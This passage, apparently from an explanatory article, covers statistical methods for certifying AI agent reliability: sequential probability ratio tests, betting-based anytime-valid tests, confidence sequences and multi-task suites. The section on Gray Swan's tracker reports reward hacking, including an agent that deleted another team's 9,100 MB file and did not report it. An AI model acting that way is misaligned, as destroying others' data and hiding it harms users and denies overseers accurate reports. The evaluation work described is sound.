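Suppose an agent succeeds twelve times and then fails on attempt 13. The ratio climbs to 2.8 over the twelve successes, then drops to 0.56 with the failure. The next 26 attempts succeed and raise it to 5.1, but a second failure on attempt 40 cuts it to 1.02. The evidence is now almost exactly balanced, as it was at the start, so the agent needs another 35 successes in a row to pass on attempt 75, with a ratio of 20.0. If both failures had come in the first five attempts, the agent would have failed the test at the second one.

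The same table works for a rule-out claim with an unacceptable rate of 10% and an acceptable rate of 2%. The first column is then the number of successes at the dangerous task.

To estimate the average length of a test, Wald divided the average logarithm of the ratio at the end by its average change per attempt. For an agent at 98%, this gives

(0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19) / (0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609) ≈ 52

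An agent with a 90% success rate needs about 31 trials on average. Near 95%, the effects of successes and failures on the log-likelihood ratio cancel out on average, so the ratio reaches a boundary only by chance. The estimated average is then (ln 19)² divided by the average squared change in the log-likelihood ratio per trial, or about 63 trials.

The smallest fixed plan for the same rates and risks is (89, 4). All three of Wald's estimates are well below its 89 attempts, but they are too low. An exact calculation that follows every possible number of failures gives longer averages:

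| True success rate | SPRT, Wald's estimate | SPRT, exact average | (89, 4) plan, stopped once the verdict is certain | SPRTs that need more than 89 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 52 | 55 | 86 | 13% |
| 95% | 63 | 77 | 77 | 31% |
| 90% | 31 | 38 | 49 | 7% |

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) needs about a third fewer attempts than the fixed plan when the agent is good. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the SPRT saves no attempts on average, and nearly a third of the tests run longer than the fixed plan's maximum.

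### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that an SPRT needs no more attempts on average than any other test whose false-pass and false-fail risks are both no higher. This holds both for an agent at the unacceptable rate and for an agent at the acceptable rate. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the SPRT in many cases needs at least 50% fewer attempts on average than a fixed test with the same risks.

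The theorem applies only to those two success rates. A developer testing a new agent doesn't know its rate, which may well lie between them. The theorem also concerns only the average test length, so it doesn't limit how long a single test can take. It assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same success rate.

### Overshooting the boundaries

Wald's estimates are too low because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. In the example, the jump is small when an agent passes, since one success raises the ratio by only 9%. A failure divides the ratio by five, so it can go from just above 1/19 to almost 1/95. The tester has then collected more evidence against the agent than the rule required, which takes extra attempts. The actual false-pass risk is 4.9% and the false-fail risk is 3.0%.

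Both risks are below 5% here, but Wald's boundaries do not guarantee that. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the boundaries only limit the sum of the two risks. With 5% targets, the sum is at most 10%, but either risk could be as high as 5.3% if the other is low enough. Boundaries of 20 and 1/20 guarantee each risk separately, which is worth the one extra attempt that a clean record would need to pass a safety test in this example (36 instead of 35).

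Fischer and Ramdas also use the evidence that is otherwise wasted when the ratio overshoots a boundary. Before each attempt, they calculate how much they can increase the next change in the ratio without breaking the error guarantee, given that any excess beyond the boundary doesn't affect the decision. Their version never stops later than the test with the cautious boundaries, and in their simulations it also needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test.

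### Rates in between and very long tests

The test can run for a long time when the agent's true rate lies between the two hypotheses. In the example, an agent with a true rate of 95% has about a 1% chance of needing more than 290 attempts, over three times as many as the fixed plan. Such an agent passes 54% of the time, so the longest tests often end in a verdict that was almost equally likely to go either way.

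Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculated exact figures for tests that distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. With both risks at 5%, a fixed test takes 135 attempts. For an agent between the two rates, at about 14%, the SPRT takes 107 attempts on average, but 1% of tests take more than 410. The SPRT loses its average advantage for such an agent when the risks are stricter. With both at 0.1%, it averages 583 attempts, while the fixed test takes 479.

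According to *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026), this weakness led Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss to ask for a test that minimizes the average number of attempts at whichever success rate makes that average highest. Novikov and colleagues computed such tests by working backwards from the last possible attempt. For distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one with 5% error risks, the optimal test averages 95 attempts at its worst rate and never takes more than 308.

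Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT comes close to this optimum and is easier to run. The tester picks a third rate between the acceptable and unacceptable rates and runs two one-sided tests at once. The agent passes if the results fit the middle rate much better than the unacceptable rate, and fails if they fit the middle rate much better than the acceptable rate. When the agent's true rate is near the middle rate, evidence builds up in both tests, so one of them soon ends.

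Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, compared the SPRT and the 2-SPRT on simulated normally distributed measurements, with 20,000 tests at each true value. When the true value was midway between the two hypothesized values, the SPRT averaged 42 observations and its longest test took 384. A 2-SPRT with nearly the same error rates averaged 37 and never took more than 77. When the true value equaled either hypothesized value, the 2-SPRT averaged 27 observations and the SPRT 24. A tester who has to book computing time in advance would probably accept those few extra observations in exchange for the much lower maximum.

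### Capping the number of attempts

Most testers have a budget, so they need a cap on attempts and a rule for tests that are still undecided when they reach it. That rule determines which risk goes up. In the example, the effects of a cap at 95 attempts are:

| Verdict if undecided after 95 attempts | False-pass risk | False-fail risk |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Fail | 4.6% | 9.4% |
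| Pass | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Pass if the likelihood ratio is above 1, otherwise fail | 5.8% | 4.8% |

Failing every undecided agent is the only one of these capped rules that keeps the false-pass risk below 5%, but it triples the false-fail risk. Under this rule, a higher cap lowers the false-fail risk, to 6.3% at 115 attempts. As with extensions to a fixed plan, the tester must choose the cap and the rule before the test starts.

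Stepanov and Novikov note that a test that always stops within a given number of attempts is still a test based on that many attempts. It can't beat the best fixed test of the same length on both risks at once, but it can reach a verdict sooner on average.

### AgentAssay's regression tests

*AgentAssay*, the testing framework with an "Inconclusive" verdict, also uses the SPRT to check whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or model has made it worse. The developer sets a required success rate and the smallest drop worth detecting. The test then checks whether the agent's results better fit the required rate or the rate after such a drop.

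*AgentAssay* gives a worked example with a required rate of 90%, a drop of 10 percentage points, a false-fail risk of 5% and a false-pass risk of 10%. It states that a fixed test needs 109 attempts, while the SPRT needs an average of about 52 if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. The figure of 34 is wrong, because Wald's formula, which the paper prints, gives about 54 attempts in both cases. The reduction in attempts for a degraded agent is therefore about 50%, not the stated 69%.

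The measured saving was larger. *AgentAssay* ran 25 repetitions on each of ten combinations of four models and three task areas (online shopping, customer support and programming). The SPRT stopped after 22 attempts in each test, compared with 100 for the fixed test, and the average cost fell from $0.287 to $0.064.

However, every attempt in the experiment succeeded, so each sequential test stopped after 22 attempts, the number of consecutive successes needed to pass under the chosen settings. An agent with occasional failures would have needed more. No agent's success rate had dropped, so the experiment could not show whether the SPRT detects a drop or how many attempts it needs to do so. For this reason, the paper reports a detection power of zero for both the SPRT and the fixed test. The shorter test also provides less evidence about p, since 22 successes in a row put the lower bound at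 87% and 100 put it at 97%.

### Running attempts in parallel

The SPRT reduces the number of attempts but can make a test take much longer. If each attempt takes five hours, 55 attempts run one after another take eleven and a half days. A tester with enough machines could run all 89 attempts of the fixed plan in five hours.

As with a fixed plan, running attempts in batches is a compromise. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the SPRT for a different purpose, to stop asking a model the same question once one answer is clearly the most common. Each batch is the smallest number of further samples that could end the test, typically two or three. In five combinations of model and benchmark, the SPRT used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than a fixed 40 samples, with similar accuracy in most cases.

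In the example of 90% against 98%, no agent can pass before attempt 35, so the tester could launch the first 35 together. An agent at 98% has a 49% chance of passing in that first batch. If exactly one of those attempts fails, the tester would launch 20 more. Batching wastes attempts on bad agents, because an agent at 90% fails the test by attempt 25 in 47% of cases, when the tester has already started all 35.

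The tester also has to process the results in an order fixed at launch, because failed attempts often take longer than successful ones. Suppose the tester launches 60 attempts at once with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and every success finishes before any failure. About the first 54 results will be successes. If the tester updates the ratio as results arrive, the agent passes after the 35th success, before any failure is recorded. To prevent this, the tester can number the attempts at launch and update the ratio in numerical order, waiting for any result that is missing.

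Stepanov and Novikov warn against another shortcut, checking the boundaries only at the end of each batch. The ratio may cross a boundary mid-batch and come back before the end, so this is a different test with different risks. To keep the risks of the original SPRT, a tester has to go through the batch one attempt at a time, stop at the first crossing and ignore later results.

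## Tests that stay valid whenever they are stopped

With a fixed plan or an SPRT, the tester chooses the stopping rule in advance. In practice, testers often watch results arrive and stop when they look good, stop because money runs out, or add attempts when they find more money. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it is common in science. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee no matter when the tester looks or stops.

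### Repeated looks at an ordinary bound

Suppose a tester calculates the exact one-sided 95% lower bound after every attempt and passes the agent as soon as the bound reaches 95%. In effect, the tester keeps extending the 59-attempt zero-failure test after each failure. The false-pass risk rises to 10.6% by attempt 153 and 14% by attempt 260, and it continues to rise after that.

If a tester chooses the number of attempts in advance, the bound is wrong in at most 5% of tests. But it goes wrong at different points in different tests, so a tester who checks it after every attempt can encounter a wrong bound in more than 5% of them.

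According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at accumulating medical trial data raise a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%. For 100 looks, *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 37% for normally distributed measurements and 23% for counts of successes and failures. With unlimited data the error rate reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes, so a tester who kept collecting data and checking the result would eventually pass any agent at exactly the unacceptable rate.

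### A bet against the unacceptable rate

The remedy is to treat the test as a betting game. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each attempt, bets part of it that the agent will succeed. The odds are fair for an agent at the unacceptable rate, which is 95% here, so a successful 19-cent bet wins 1 cent. No strategy makes money on average if the agent's true rate is 95% or lower, but a sensible one does if the rate is higher. The bettor's wealth measures the evidence that the agent is better than 95%.

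Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use this game to certify groups of agents that work together, and it applies equally to one agent. Each attempt multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the unacceptable rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The bettor must choose λ before seeing the result, and keeping it below 1/p₀ ensures that a failure never takes everything.

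The agent passes if the wealth ever reaches $20. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of passing to 5% if the agent's rate is at or below p₀. To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. The game is fair at best, so the average final wealth is at most the $1 stake. If more than 5% of games reached $20, those games alone would bring the average above $1. This holds for games of any length, so the tester can check the wealth after every attempt and stop at any time.

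The wealth is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the claim under test is true, averages at most 1 whenever the tester stops. Here the claim is that each attempt has at most a 95% chance of success, given everything that happened before it. The attempts don't have to be independent, but an average success rate of 95% is not enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a single coin toss that decides whether all attempts succeed or all fail. Each attempt then has a 50% success rate, but a test with p₀ = 50% and λ = 1 passes half the time.

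### Certifying 95%

If the tester expects the agent to succeed 99% of the time, the bet that makes wealth grow fastest is

λ = (0.99 − 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.842

The bettor then risks 80% of the current wealth on each attempt. A success multiplies the wealth by 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. These are the same factors as in an SPRT of 95% against 99%, so this test is an SPRT without a fail boundary.

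A clean record reaches $20 after 73 attempts, compared with 59 for the zero-failure test. Each failure costs about 39 additional successes but doesn't end the test:

| Failures so far | Attempts in a fixed plan that allows them | Betting test passes on reaching attempt | Agent at 99% has passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 48% |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | 72% |
| 2 | 124 | 153 | 84% |
| 3 | 153 | 193 | 90% |
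| 4 | 181 | 233 | 94% |

A tester using a fixed plan has to pick one row before starting. The betting test uses every row, and its false-pass risk stays at about 4.9% however long it runs. It needs 14 more attempts when the record is clean, but it lets the tester continue after a failure.

An agent with a 99% success rate needs 122 attempts on average to pass the betting test. Under the (181, 4) plan, it needs at least 177 attempts but has a 96% chance of passing. The betting test must allow up to 273 attempts to give the agent the same chance.

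The tester can also give up at any time without raising the false-pass risk. An agent that fails three of its first ten attempts would need 183 successes in a row to pass, so few testers would continue. If the testing budget runs out, the tester can record the current wealth and resume from it months later, if the agent and test conditions have not changed. Restarting with a new dollar would give the agent a second 5% chance of a false pass.

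A test that stops short of $20 still yields some evidence. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that 1 divided by the highest wealth so far can serve as a p-value, even if the test then continues. A peak of $8, for example, gives a p-value of at most 0.125.

A pass also remains valid if the wealth later falls, since Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software keeps a certificate after 340 consecutive failures. Keeping it is consistent with the test's error rate, but nobody should release such an agent, because that many failures would be overwhelming evidence that the agent or its environment had changed, or that the pass was false.

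### Choosing the bet when the true rate is unknown

Ville's inequality holds for any permitted bet, but a poor bet can keep a good agent from passing. The bet for 99% tends to lose wealth in the long run if the agent's true success rate is 97%. In a typical 100 attempts, the 97 successes multiply the wealth by about 55, but the three failures divide it by 125. Such an agent passes only about 49% of the time, however long the test runs.

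Bhardwaj and colleagues tested six bet sizes in simulation, using 8,000 sequences of 500 attempts and agents whose success rate was exactly the unacceptable rate of 80%. The false-pass rate never exceeded 4.71%. They also report that the average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 attempts with the largest bet to 403.9 with the smallest, and conclude that a badly chosen bet can make detection 28 times slower. However, those averages cover only the false passes of agents at 80%, so they don't show how quickly a good agent passes. With the largest bet, an agent at 90% passes less than 30% of the time, because one failure removes 99% of the wealth. With the smallest bet, the same agent always passes eventually, after about 257 attempts on average. The best bet reduces that average to about 83.

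To avoid relying on a single guess, a tester can split the dollar among several bets and add up the results, which is called a mixture. The mixture's wealth is never less than the wealth the best bet would have with the whole dollar, multiplied by that bet's share. Suppose the tester puts a third of a dollar each on success rates of 97%, 99% and 99.9%. A clean record now passes after 72 attempts, one sooner than before, because the bet on 99.9% grows faster. A record with one failure passes after 129 attempts instead of 113. In return, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time is certain to pass eventually, in no more than about 850 attempts on average.

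Alternatively, the tester can adjust the bet to the agent's record so far, and the guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier attempts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to search for weak spots, meaning kinds of input on which a system scores below a required level. The auditor uses earlier results to choose each new case and bets that the system will do badly. In one experiment, a language model extracted social details, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Across the experiments, adapting bets to the estimated failure rate generally revealed weak spots more often than using fixed bets.

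### Confidence sequences

A tester may want a running estimate of p as well as a verdict. A confidence sequence gives a new range for p after every attempt, and with 95% probability all of these ranges contain the true p. An ordinary interval has a 95% probability of containing p only when the number of attempts is chosen in advance.

To build one, the tester bets against every possible value of p at once and keeps the values against which the wealth has never reached $20. If each bettor spreads the dollar evenly over all success rates from 0 to 1, the arithmetic is simple. After x successes in n attempts, a value of p stays in the range if

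P(X = x) > 1 / (20(n + 1))

where P(X = x) is the ordinary binomial probability at that p. After ten successes in ten attempts, the range starts at 58%, compared with 69% for the exact two-sided interval. It takes 158 clean attempts to raise the lower end to 95%, more than twice as many as with the bet for 99%, because much of the money goes on success rates that turn out to be far too low.

More general formulas can be much less efficient. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops testing once the whole range for a model's error rate is on one side of a limit. After n samples, its 95% range extends on each side of the observed rate by

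√( ln(2 log₂(2n) / 0.05) / (2n) )

By this formula, certifying a 95% success rate would take more than 1,200 attempts without a failure. It takes that many because the formula allows for as much chance variation as an agent at 50% would show, and results vary far less near 100%. But for an agent at exactly 50%, the range shrinks slightly too fast, so the true rate is certain to fall outside it eventually.

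*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a simulation. When there was no real difference, repeated checks of an ordinary interval gave a false positive 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one planned check. A cautious anytime-valid method gave no false positives in 10,000 simulations. An error rate that far below the permitted level usually means the method needs more data to detect a real difference.

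### A few planned looks

Testers who run attempts in parallel batches rarely need to look at the results after every attempt. A group-sequential design fixes a small number of looks in advance and sets a threshold at each look strict enough to keep the total error at 5%. In McPherson's example of ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each look is sufficient, according to the James Lind Library. Clinical trials have long used such designs, and Dodge and Romig's two-stage acceptance plans are similar.

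If a 95% success rate is unacceptable, a tester could run up to three batches of 76 attempts. The agent passes if it has no failures after the first batch, at most two in total after the second, or at most five in total after the third. An agent with a 95% success rate has a 2.0% chance of passing after the first batch, 1.1% after the second and 1.6% after the third, so the total risk of a false pass is 4.8%. An agent with a 99% success rate passes 98% of the time and uses about 130 attempts on average.

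If the tester instead used the bet for 99% and checked the wealth only at the end of the same three batches, the agent would pass with no failures after the first batch, at most one after the second or at most three after the third. An agent at 99% would pass only 84% of the time, because the betting test allows for looks that this tester never takes. However, the betting test can continue to a fourth batch, while the three-look design has already used all its allowed error risk.

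Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024) make a similar comparison for online experiments at Yahoo in *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance*. They find that the simplest design, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the planned looks, tends to do better than always-valid methods when there are 20 or fewer looks. It is also easy to adapt to an agent test, because the tester only needs an ordinary exact bound at a higher confidence level. With five looks, each would use 99% instead of 95%.

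### Measured savings in model evaluation

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies a group-sequential design to records of 206 models that answer questions about images. The method adds test questions in batches of 100 and widens the confidence interval to account for checking the results repeatedly. Testing stops when the results meet a condition chosen by the user, such as a sufficiently narrow interval or a score clearly above or below a threshold.

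Stopping when the margin of error reached ±2.5 points cut the number of questions by 80%. Stopping when further questions barely improved precision cut it by 44%, with a margin of error only 0.13 points wider than the full benchmark's. In a screening task, the method used 30% of the questions to reject models that scored below 60 and measure the others to within ±2 points.

When two models' scores differed by more than two points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%.

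These percentages don't transfer directly to agent reliability. The full image benchmark has about 14,400 questions, far more than most users need, so stopping early could save many of them. A 60-attempt agent test has no such surplus, because measuring a 95% success rate to within 2.5 points takes about 300 attempts, even without any allowance for repeated looks. The design also relies on the bell-curve approximation, which is poor for small samples with almost no failures, so an agent tester should calculate the pass limits from the binomial formula, as in the three-batch example. *CELEUS* (2026) also stops a language-model evaluation at a target precision, but it uses e-processes, so its error guarantee doesn't depend on a schedule of looks.

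### What a hard budget allows

An anytime-valid test that uses up its budget before reaching $20 ends without a verdict. The risk of a false pass is still at most 5%, but the lack of a pass is weak evidence against the agent. With a budget of 100 attempts, even an agent with 99% reliability would fail to pass about half the time.

A budget in hours or dollars needs more care than one in attempts, because the results can affect when it runs out. If failed attempts take longer than successful ones, the attempt in progress when the budget runs out is more likely than usual to be a failure. Discarding that attempt biases the record in the agent's favor. To prevent this, the tester can launch an attempt only if the remaining budget covers the most it could use. The decision to launch then depends only on earlier attempts, so the betting guarantee holds.

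*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses a similar reservation rule to guarantee that evaluation never exceeds a fixed running time. But the paper does not claim that its statistical bounds hold when rounds are skipped or when averaging stops because time has run out.

No clever choice of attempts can fully make up for a small budget. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a planned set of N series of attempts, each of which counts as a success only if, for example, every attempt in it succeeds. A series might fail only at its last attempt, so an unfinished one may reveal nothing about its result. If the budget covers m complete series, they prove that the average squared error of any estimate is, in the worst case, at least

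(N − m)(N + 2) / (6N²(m + 2))

If a tester plans 100 series but can fund only 10, the typical error is therefore at least 11 percentage points in the worst case. If the tester can fund 50, it is at least 4 points. These minimums apply even if the tester uses earlier results to decide what to run next.

Cheng and colleagues also show that a tester can have the right score without being able to prove it. Suppose a tester plans to run 880 coding tasks five times each, and each task would give the same result all five times. Running each task once gives the exact score, but the tester can't know that the other four runs would have agreed, so a valid confidence interval has to stay wide. Repeating some tasks provides evidence of that agreement. Limited to 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues ran every task once and repeated 220 of them. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the planned runs at random, this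 gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

The method did much worse on agents. In series of up to two agent attempts, its intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons, so agent testers currently have little reason to prefer it.

Zhou and colleagues prove another limit for audits that search for weak spots. If an auditor has a budget of m cases to find one, no anytime-valid test can usefully certify before the mth case that the search has failed. Because the search might still succeed in the remaining cases, any such test would pass a sound system early no more often than its permitted error rate. With a budget of 50 cases, an auditor could therefore fail a system after 20 but could not pass it before the 50th. Even then, the pass applies only to that auditor's search. In the paper's simulations, audits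 with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a real weak spot.

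## Many tasks and attempts that are not independent

The pass rules so far apply to repeated, independent attempts at one task. Most safety evaluations use a suite of different tasks, and a tester may want to make any of these claims about the result:

- The agent's success rate, averaged over the tasks in the suite, is at least 95%.
- Its success rate, averaged over the wider population of tasks that the suite represents, is at least 95%.
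- Its success rate is at least 95% on every task in the suite.

A developer who calls an agent "95% reliable" could mean any of three things, and each needs a different sample. For an average success rate over the test suite, the tester makes the same number of attempts at every task. For an average over the population of tasks, the tester draws a new task at random for each attempt. For a minimum success rate on every task, the tester makes enough attempts at each task to test it separately.

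With zero-failure tests, a suite of 20 tasks and a false-pass risk of 5%, the costs are:

| Claim | Sample | Attempts, all successful |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 20 tasks is at least 95% | 3 attempts at each task | 60 |
| Average over the population is at least 95% | 1 attempt at each of 59 randomly drawn tasks | 59 |
| At least 95% on every one of the 20 tasks | 59 attempts at each task | 1,180 |

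The 60-attempt test works even if some tasks are much harder than others, because an agent that averages 95% is most likely to succeed on all 60 attempts when its success rate is 95% on every task.

More attempts at the same 20 tasks can't replace fresh tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 86% of the tasks in the population and always fails on the rest. It has about a 5% chance of passing every task in a random sample of 20. A perfect record on 20 tasks therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent's average success rate across the population is at least 86%, whether the tester ran each task once or a thousand times.

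### Differences between tasks and noise between runs

Milletarì and Kundu treat a suite as M tasks drawn at random from a population, with N attempts at each. The variance of the average success rate is then

Var = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates from task to task, and E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single attempt's result around its task's rate, averaged over tasks. More attempts per task shrink only the run-to-run noise in the second term, while more tasks shrink both terms. If the claim covers only the tasks in the suite, the first term drops out.

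Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points when used to estimate the population average. Pooling all 400 attempts, as if each came from a different task, gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. This narrows the 95% interval from about ±15 points to ±5. Pooling also slightly overstates the standard error of the average over those 20 tasks alone, which is 2.0 points.

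To calculate the correct standard error, the tester averages the results for each task, takes the standard deviation of the 20 averages and divides it by √20. The result reflects variation both between tasks and between attempts at the same task.

The formula also shows how best to divide 400 attempts when success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of the population average |
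|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Trying 55 different tasks once each gives about as precise an estimate as trying 20 tasks 20 times each, so new tasks are better than repeated attempts when the claim is about the whole population of tasks.

Repeated attempts can still make sense if tasks take a lot of resources to build. If building one task takes as many resources as running t attempts, the best number of attempts per task is √(t · E[p(1 − p)]/τ²). In this example, that is ten attempts per task when t = 50. Repeats are also the only way to tell whether the agent failed a task because the task was hard or because of bad luck.

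All of this assumes the tester drew the tasks at random. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. In their example, three quarters of requests are for a task the agent completes 20% of the time, and the rest are for a task it completes 80% of the time. The agent's true average success rate is 35%, but a suite that weighted the two tasks equally would measure 50%, however often the tester ran it.

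Studies that compare types of tasks can also overstate how much evidence they have. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The models were less consistent in the details they gave their tools when the request was ambiguous (0.52 versus 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale, p = 0.001). However, all six models ran the same four ambiguous tasks, so the evidence about ambiguous requests in general comes from only four examples. Yagubyan acknowledges that an analysis treating the tasks as random draws would have been more appropriate.

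### Run-to-run variation in real benchmarks

Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve agent configurations on 500 software repairs. The standard deviation of a configuration's score from run to run was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. Using the median, they calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents requires nine runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts, and that a 1-point difference requires 36 runs per agent, or 18,000 attempts.

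Those numbers cover only run-to-run noise, so they apply only to claims about these 500 repairs. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one set-up, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. For similar repairs in general, a single run has a standard error of 2.1 points, because the choice of repairs adds a second error of about 1.5 points and the variances of the two errors add. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from 1.5 to 0.5 points for these 500 repairs, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 points for similar repairs in general.

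A stable average can hide large changes on individual tasks. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent built on GPT-4 completed between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each of six runs, but completed 32.7% at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such change in two attempts by Qwen3-32B at the same repair. The first 93 tokens were identical, but the model then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other. Only the wider search led to a successful repair.

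A suite can have more than two levels. The 507 office tasks in Thinkingbox, for example, come from five business settings. Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 52%, and the standard error of that figure depends on the claim:

- For these 507 tasks, it is at most 0.5 points.
- For similar tasks in the same five settings, it is 1.5 points.
- For business settings in general, it would be 3.3 points if the five were a random sample. With so few settings, the 95% interval would be about ±9 points.

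Giving two agents the same tasks removes most of the variation between tasks from their comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training. Its average on the retail tasks rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 0.8. With different tasks for each version, the standard error would have been about 5.9 points, too large to distinguish the gain from chance. Despite the higher average, the success rate fell on 16 of the 98 retail tasks, although chance may explain some of those declines.

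### A certificate for every task

For a single verdict on all 20 tasks, 59 attempts per task with no failures are enough. If the agent's success rate on any task is 95% or lower, it will succeed on all 59 attempts at that task less than 5% of the time, and the suite can't pass otherwise.

A tester who wants to certify tasks individually needs more attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds exactly 95% of the time on all 20 tasks. With 59 attempts per task, at least one task would wrongly earn a certificate 63% of the time. To keep that risk at 5%, the tester can give each task a twentieth of it, or 0.25%, which is called a Bonferroni correction. The number of attempts per task is then

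n = ln(0.0025) / ln(0.95) = 116.8

or 117 clean attempts per task and 2,340 in all. The correction is valid even if results on different tasks are related, for example because the tasks share a server. A suite of 100 tasks would need 149 clean attempts per task.

Good agents would usually fail these tests. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task would earn only about six of the 20 certificates on average. It would pass the 1,180-attempt test, which allows no failures on any task, about once in 140,000 tries. The tester could keep both the false-pass and false-fail risks for the whole suite below 5% by running roughly 310 attempts per task, about 6,200 in total, and allowing up to nine failures on each task. At $168 each, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network, those attempts would cost about $1 million. A tester with less money could require the minimum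 success rate only on the few tasks where failure would do the most harm, and accept an average success rate across the rest.

### Average cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tracker's scores measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios are spread over 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

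The scores of the 20 models range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That difference is far too large to be chance, but an average shows little about any one scenario. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% could mean that it cheated in about 4% of runs in every scenario, or every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs in a single scenario. A company that plans to use an agent for work like one of the scenarios should look at the detailed results, which Gray Swan also publishes.

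The suite is also small for a claim about ordinary tasks in general. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on its cheating rate across such tasks would still be 11%, just as a perfect record on 20 tasks supports a claim of only 86% reliability. If scenarios in the same environment tend to give the same result, the sample is closer to 11 independent cases, and the limit rises to 24%.

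### How correlation makes clean records easier

Repeated attempts at a single task can also depend on one another. For example, if a tester runs attempts in sessions, a hidden condition such as a slow server may change the agent's success rate from one session to the next. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a session are. It is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if all attempts in a session always have the same result.

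An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has a 12% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. If its rate still averages 90% but the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the chance of twenty straight successes in one session is about 46%. Each success makes it more likely that the session is a good one, so the next success becomes more likely too. The chance of success is 90% on the first attempt, 92% on the second if the first succeeded, and 98% on the twentieth if all the others did. Multiplying these chances gives

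P(n successes in a row) = (a/(a + b)) · ((a + 1)/(a + b + 1)) · … · ((a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1))

with a = 3.6 and b = 0.4. In general, a is the average success rate multiplied by (1 − ρ)/ρ, and b is the average failure rate multiplied by the same factor.

The formula assumes that the success rate varies between sessions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Other distributions with the same average and correlation give different answers. If the server is down in about 2% of sessions and the agent succeeds 92% of the time in the others, the chance of twenty straight successes is 18%. If the agent never fails in 64% of sessions and succeeds 72% of the time in the rest, the chance is 64%. In every case, twenty straight successes are more likely than they would be if the attempts were independent.

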